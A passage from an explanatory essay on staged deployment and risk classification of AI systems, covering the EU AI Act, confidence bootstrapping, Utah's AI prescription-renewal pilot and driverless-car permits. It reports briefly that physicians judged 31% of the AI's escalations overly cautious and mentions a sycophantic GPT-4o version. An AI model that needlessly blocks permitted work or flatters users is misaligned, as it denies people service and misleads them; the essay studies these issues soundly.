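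| Correlation | One outage can cause 200 similar errors | One fault can affect every newborn with failing kidneys | Many employers can reject the same person |
| Who bears the loss | Mainly the company | Patients, who may not know about the system | Applicants, who have little choice |
| Cost of screening | About $300 | About 4,400 hours of pharmacists' time | About 33 hours of recruiters' time |
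| Decision | Release after a brief check and keep a record | Screen first | Screen first, then sample the rejections |

None of the vetoes applies to the router, as long as someone counts the losses of customers whose language it handles badly. The first veto applies to the dose recommender, and favourable answers to the other questions can't override it.

The CV sorter can seriously harm an applicant when many employers use it, even if each employer sees its own decision as low-risk. An applicant rejected by one employer can apply elsewhere, human recruiters also overlook good people, and a company that misses one strong candidate will usually find another among the remaining 999. But if ten employers use the same sorter and it makes the same mistake each time, a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant becomes a 20% chance that all ten reject that person. If the employers'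 errors were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 10 million. An applicant rejected by all ten may be out of work for months.

The applicants also have little say. Someone who needs a job can hardly refuse the employer's use of the software, and can seldom tell from a rejection letter whether the software made a mistake. The third veto therefore applies unless the employer offers a real way to challenge the result, such as a review by a recruiter before the job is filled.

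The employer could learn about mistakes while using the system by sending a random 2% of the rejected CVs to recruiters, but this would be slow. Suppose recruiters would have interviewed 10% of the rejected applicants under 50 and 20% of those over 50. The employer would need to check roughly 200 rejections from each group to have about a four in five chance of detecting this difference. A 2% sample supplies 18 CVs a month, so collecting 400 would take about 22 months even if the groups were the same size.

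Before release, the employer could instead run the sorter on old applications and have recruiters read 400 that it rejects. They should judge these CVs without knowing the sorter's decision. At five minutes each, this takes 33 hours, and no applicant loses a job through it. The recruiters may have prejudices too, so more than one of them should read each doubtful CV. The test is quick enough that even an employer who considers CV sorting low-risk has little reason to refuse it.

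The employer could also change how it uses the software. If recruiters read every CV and the software only suggests people they may have overlooked, its mistakes do much less damage. But recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment relied on AI more automatically when it was better, so the employer would have to check that its own recruiters were still reading every CV.

### How rules sort uses

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by purpose rather than by the eight criteria above. According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law requires an outside body to assess, or because its intended purpose falls within one of eight areas, such as employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The router's ordinary work falls outside both groups.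 The dose recommender would normally qualify as high-risk under the rules for medical devices, and the CV sorter because of its use in employment.

The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying AI systems as high-risk on 19 May 2026. Under the draft, the classification of a safety component depends partly on what would happen if the system failed. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that most smart-home appliances are not high-risk if a failure would only cause discomfort or higher bills. Software that makes a household gas burner more efficient is high-risk, even if the provider says its purpose is to save energy, because a failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or an explosion.

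Systems in the eight areas can escape the high-risk class if they do not pose a significant risk. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists four kinds of task that may qualify:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing a person's assessment
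- preparing for an assessment in one of the listed areas

A tool that only puts CVs into a standard layout might be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk in these areas, so a tool that predicts how well each applicant would do the job would probably not be exempt.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, write technical documentation, declare that it conforms to the rules and register it before release. An employer that builds an agent to sift CVs can become a provider itself, even if it uses someone else's general-purpose model. Organisations that only use a high-risk system have lighter duties, such as telling the people affected and assigning competent staff to oversee it.

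These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the eight areas, including CV sorters. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. Existing medical device rules continue to apply in the meantime.

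In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 created a "high-impact" category for AI that federal agencies use. A use is high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them afterwards and give people a way to appeal, though limited pilots can be exempt. A CV sorter would be high-impact if an agency's officials relied mainly on its ranking. The memorandum does not bind private employers.

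Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook has a simpler scheme. Its section *Deploying AI* gives a decision tree for choosing a technology that begins with whether the stakes are high or low. If they are low, being better than the competition may be enough. If they are high, the textbook recommends well-tested components and a cost-benefit analysis that includes everyone affected. A program that reminds doctors of diagnoses they may have forgotten might be low-stakes, but it becomes high-stakes if doctors rely on it. The textbook also warns that a low error rate does not make a use low-stakes. A self-driving car may be very unlikely to meet a particular strange object on the road, but with millions of cars, one of them almost certainly will.

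The tree does not cover whether anyone would notice an error, and the models and legal categories largely omit this too. An assessor who followed the textbook could correctly call a use low-stakes and then trust a record that omitted most of the system's errors.

A system's legal class can also understate or overstate its actual risk. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o could do harm on a large scale, but general conversation is not one of the EU's eight high-risk areas. Conversely, a CV sorter that profiles applicants is high-risk in law even if a small firm uses it only to set the order in which its owner reads all the applications. Its mistakes would then probably not prevent anyone from getting an interview.

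A use can become more dangerous while its official description stays the same. The router would still be "software for sorting customer support messages" after gas leak reports began to arrive. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* notes that a provider can't rely on a disclaimer or a narrow description to avoid the high-risk class if people will realistically use the system for a high-risk purpose. But nobody will reconsider the classification until someone notices that the messages have changed, and the support manager is likely to notice well before a regulator.

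## Widening a system's authority as its record grows

A company that decides to learn about its router in use can give it tickets gradually. Staff could run it on 300 old tickets, let it sort 50 live ones a day for two weeks, and hand over the rest only if it passes a test that the manager set beforehand. This staged release combines the two routes to trust. The old tickets are a light form of screening, and the small share of live traffic limits the harm a fault can do. Staff then use the record from each stage to decide whether to give the router more work or send it back to its developers.

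Widening a system's authority means giving it either more cases of the same kind or a new power, such as closing spam or issuing refunds. A new power needs its own first stage, because the existing record provides almost no evidence about it.

### How much further operation a record supports

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed "confidence bootstrapping", a mathematical approach to letting a system handle more cases of the same kind, with self-driving cars in mind. A short record can support a claim about a car's next limited stretch of driving, but cannot show that the car will be safe for its whole life. Salako and Muhammad summarise the method as linking each stage of deployment to a conservative estimate of the chance of completing a finite "confidence horizon" without a failure. Safe driving in one stage then improves the estimate for the next.

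To simplify, suppose a hospital's engineers are 90% sure that the dose recommender has no lethal fault, and have no idea how often it would fail if they are wrong. Before the first patient, the chance of an early lethal error could be as high as 10%, because a faulty recommender might fail immediately. Now suppose it has made n recommendations without a lethal error. A recommender that fails often would almost certainly have failed already, and one that fails extremely rarely will probably get through the next stretch too, so the worst case is a failure rate between these extremes.

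If a faulty recommender had a chance x of getting through the first n recommendations, the chance of at least one lethal error in the next m is

0.1 × (x − x^(1 + m/n)) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1x).

The engineers don't know x, so they use the value that makes the result largest.

| Length of the next stretch | Highest chance of a lethal error in it |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the record so far | 0.4% |
| As long as the record so far | 2.6% |
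| Ten times the record so far | 7.3% |

The risk depends only on the ratio m/n. A record of 1,000 clean recommendations supports another 100 at a risk of 0.4%, and a record of 10,000 supports another 1,000 at the same risk. If the hospital accepted a risk of at most 1% per stage, it could extend the record by about 29% each time, and after nine stages the record would be roughly ten times as long.

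Expanding in stages gives the hospital a chance to stop after a faulty recommender's first lethal error, before the same fault reaches many more patients, but it does not make that first error less likely. The figures also depend heavily on the engineers' initial 90% belief. If they start out only 50% sure, the risk over a stretch of use as long as the record rises from 2.6% to 17%. Their initial belief has to come from screening or experience with similar systems, and a single lethal error would refute it.

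### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing in stages whether an AI system can renew prescriptions. State and federal laws do not allow AI to do this, but according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic, which runs the system, signed its agreement with the state in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026.

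Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how an AI system renews prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a prescription data network, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent tests and whether the drug is working. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes vitamin D, but also the blood thinner apixaban and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

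Under the agreement, physicians check the system's decisions in three phases. The right-hand column assumes one renewal per patient, no errors and no changes to the system.

| Phase | Cases that physicians review | Timing of the review | 95% ceiling on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal | 1.2% |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | After the system has issued it | 0.24%, counting both phases |
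| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | After the system has issued it | Depends on the number of renewals |

Other accounts of the phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the AI handles that class autonomously. The permitted drugs fall into at least nine classes, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 reviews in phase one instead of 250. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, not all of them.

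The state first had several medical professionals examine the proposal, and it adopted many of their suggestions. Doctronic also submitted a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. The study also covered a different task, because an urgent-care patient usually has a new complaint, while a patient renewing a drug may have taken it for years.

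### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter that recommended suspending the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this review, a patient might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

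The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a licensed physician was still reviewing every decision, so the pilot already met the standard of care. Officials required monthly reports from Doctronic, could change or cancel the pilot, and would move to phase two only after the system had shown consistent safety. They also invited the board to examine the data with them.

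The reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, in which a physician can stop a bad renewal before a patient takes it. But the board's argument also applies to the later phases, in which the system will issue renewals before a physician sees them. The officials promised that in phase two clinicians would review each renewal soon after it was issued, and that in phase three they would review a random sample. They did not say how safe the system would have to be to reach those phases. The agreement lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but does not set the results the system needs to leave phase one.

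### The first five months

The state published the pilot's first results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

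A second physician then reviewed the recommendations that the first had questioned. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would still be in doubt after the second review.

The 97% figure is generous, because the second physician looked only at cases where the first had disagreed with the AI. A second review of the 655 approved renewals might have raised new doubts, and questioning even 5% of them would have added 33 doubtful cases. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but it also means a single physician's opinion is an uncertain standard for judging the system.

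Agreement also doesn't show that the patient had a good outcome. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug and the AI did not ask the right question, both the AI and the physician could approve a dangerous renewal. The physicians worked for Doctronic and were reviewing a decision the AI had already made, which can sway even an expert. The state has since begun an independent review.

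About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had notified the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and the physicians as at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The absence of reported incidents is evidence about the AI and the physicians together, so it does not show what would have happened without the physicians.

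### Whether 250 clean renewals would be enough

If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the error rate would be below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. At 10,000 renewals a month, about 120 could still be wrong. In the actual record, 3% of recommendations are still in doubt. If those were all errors in a sample of 250, the upper bound would be between 5% and 6%.

For many of the drugs on the list, 1.2% would be good enough to start phase two. An unnecessary month of vitamin D rarely hurts anyone, and a physician who reviews the renewal the next day can cancel it. But a patient whose kidneys have deteriorated may bleed on an unchanged dose of a blood thinner. The first veto, for grave and irreversible harm, applies to renewing the blood thinner, even though the system's official task is the same for both drugs.

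Counting all drugs together hides this difference. If 12 of the first 250 patients took blood thinners and all 12 renewals were correct, the ceiling on the error rate for blood thinners would be 22%. Counting 250 patients in each drug class would lower it to 1.2% if all their renewals were correct, so the version Becker's describes is much safer. Even 250 correct renewals would be weak evidence about an error that kills one patient in 10,000, so the state should look for such errors with constructed cases before allowing the AI to renew these drugs alone.

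The reviews in phase three would be slow to find such an error. If it happened once in 10,000 renewals and the system issued 10,000 a month, a 5% sample would include one such case every 20 months on average, and a 10% sample one every ten months. Reports from pharmacists and a check of the patients' hospital admissions would probably reveal it sooner.

The comparison should also include what happens without the AI. Physicians make mistakes too, and Doctronic pointed out in its proposal that they often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. Some patients run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment. Matt Pavelle, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 people in the United States die preventable deaths each year because they don't take their medicines, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. If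 the pilot prevented even a small part of this harm, it could do more good than harm at an error rate of 1%. But about three months in, the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

### Pressure to widen the pilot

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised two other problems in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. TechTarget reports that she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients, and that she warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it faced at first.

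The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue, and Becker's reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance covering the AI. The state's slides list clearer liability terms among its later improvements. They also name Mello as a member of the state's advisory group on AI in healthcare.

Her second warning is harder to answer. The agreement allows regular updates and training the AI on clinical outcomes, but does not require physicians to start a new count afterwards. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, said after the first results that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it did so after the 250th patient, the system entering phase two would be more permissive than the one physicians had checked. The state has shown no hurry to loosen the system, and called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new one.

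Seven months after it began, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. The state had formed a working group with the medical board, removed one drug from the list, and tightened the requirements for health records and continuity of care. The American College of Physicians wants the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

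Meanwhile the state has approved three other pilots, which it announced on 5 October 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic's does, and another will plan pelvic floor therapy. The third will have a new power, to issue first prescriptions for acne, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) also reports. Licensed clinicians will supervise all three at the start. This is the right way to begin, because Doctronic's renewals are poor evidence of how another company's system will choose a first treatment.

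### Permits for driverless vehicles

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) widens the authority of driverless vehicles through three permits. The first allows testing with a safety driver, the second testing without one, and the third use by the public. Under rules adopted in 2026, a manufacturer must complete 50,000 test miles for ordinary cars, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, at each testing stage before it can apply for the next permit.

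Unlike Utah's benchmarks, these are definite numbers, but they measure how far a vehicle has driven more than how safely. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 per 50,000. A car with five times that rate would still have a 39% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. In the first stage, the safety driver also prevents some crashes, as Utah's physicians prevent some bad renewals. The mileage mainly ensures that a vehicle has driven in ordinary traffic with a safety driver before it drives without one. The DMV therefore needs other evidence of safety, and it requires manufacturers to submit a safety case.

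The DMV can also withdraw the permits it grants. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver but let it continue testing with one. The DMV said Cruise had not at first shown it the footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A regulator that depends on the company for the record may learn too late that it should act. The 2026 rules also allow smaller restrictions, such as limits on fleet size, speed or where the cars may drive.

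AI developers can take similar steps when their own staff use a system. In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing internal use of a model designed for long tasks and later restoring limited use. After a repair, it makes sense to restore access gradually, because the successes before the pause came from a system that has since changed.

### How users widen authority themselves

A system often gains authority informally, as its users stop checking it. Anthropic measured this among users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent take every action without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

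Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This can be a sensible way to supervise a programming agent, since a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. It is less suitable for an action such as deleting a customer's data, where an interruption may come too late.

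The figures do not show whether the experienced users were right to trust the agent. People who had bad experiences may have given up before reaching 750 sessions, and those who stayed may have set it harder tasks, which would need more interruptions. People also tend to pay less attention when a system rarely fails. Similarly, repeat use by Doctronic's patients, which Pavelle described as "off the charts", shows that they find the service convenient, but few of them could recognise a missed drug interaction.

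A company can account for these habits by setting the limits itself. It might let experienced staff approve file edits automatically but require everyone to confirm each payment, no matter how many earlier payments have gone well.

### Designing a stage

People should set the test for advancing to the next stage before they see the results of the current one. For low-risk cases, requiring zero errors is usually a poor test. If Utah required 250 vitamin D renewals without an error, a system that erred 0.5% of the time would pass 29% of the time, and the company would be tempted to keep trying until it passed. If the state allowed up to two errors, the same system would pass 87% of the time, while one that erred 3% of the time would pass 2% of the time. For blood thinners, the state could keep the same limit for minor errors but refuse to advance the system after any dangerous one.

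Someone who gains nothing if the system passes should judge the cases. In Utah, outside physicians could decide on a sample of prescription renewals before learning what the AI had recommended. They could also phone some of the patients to check whether the AI had recorded their medicines correctly, because reviewing the AI's notes can't establish that.

Each stage also needs a result that returns the system to an earlier stage. Utah and Doctronic can each end their agreement at any time and for any reason, but officials may hesitate to do something so drastic over a few doubtful renewals. A smaller, automatic step would be easier to take. For example, one dangerous renewal of a blood thinner could return that class of drugs to phase one, while the AI continued to renew vitamin D. The company would have to keep enough physicians available to resume that work.

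After a substantial change, the count should start again for whatever the change affects. If Doctronic made its system less cautious, physicians could compare the two versions on past cases, as the router's manager can on old tickets. But a new version may ask patients different questions and get different answers, so physicians would still need to check some new renewals before they reach the pharmacy. Adding a drug should also start a new count for that drug. Doctronic hopes to add GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity and which most patients inject. Its present record contains no injectables, because the company left them all off the original list for safety.
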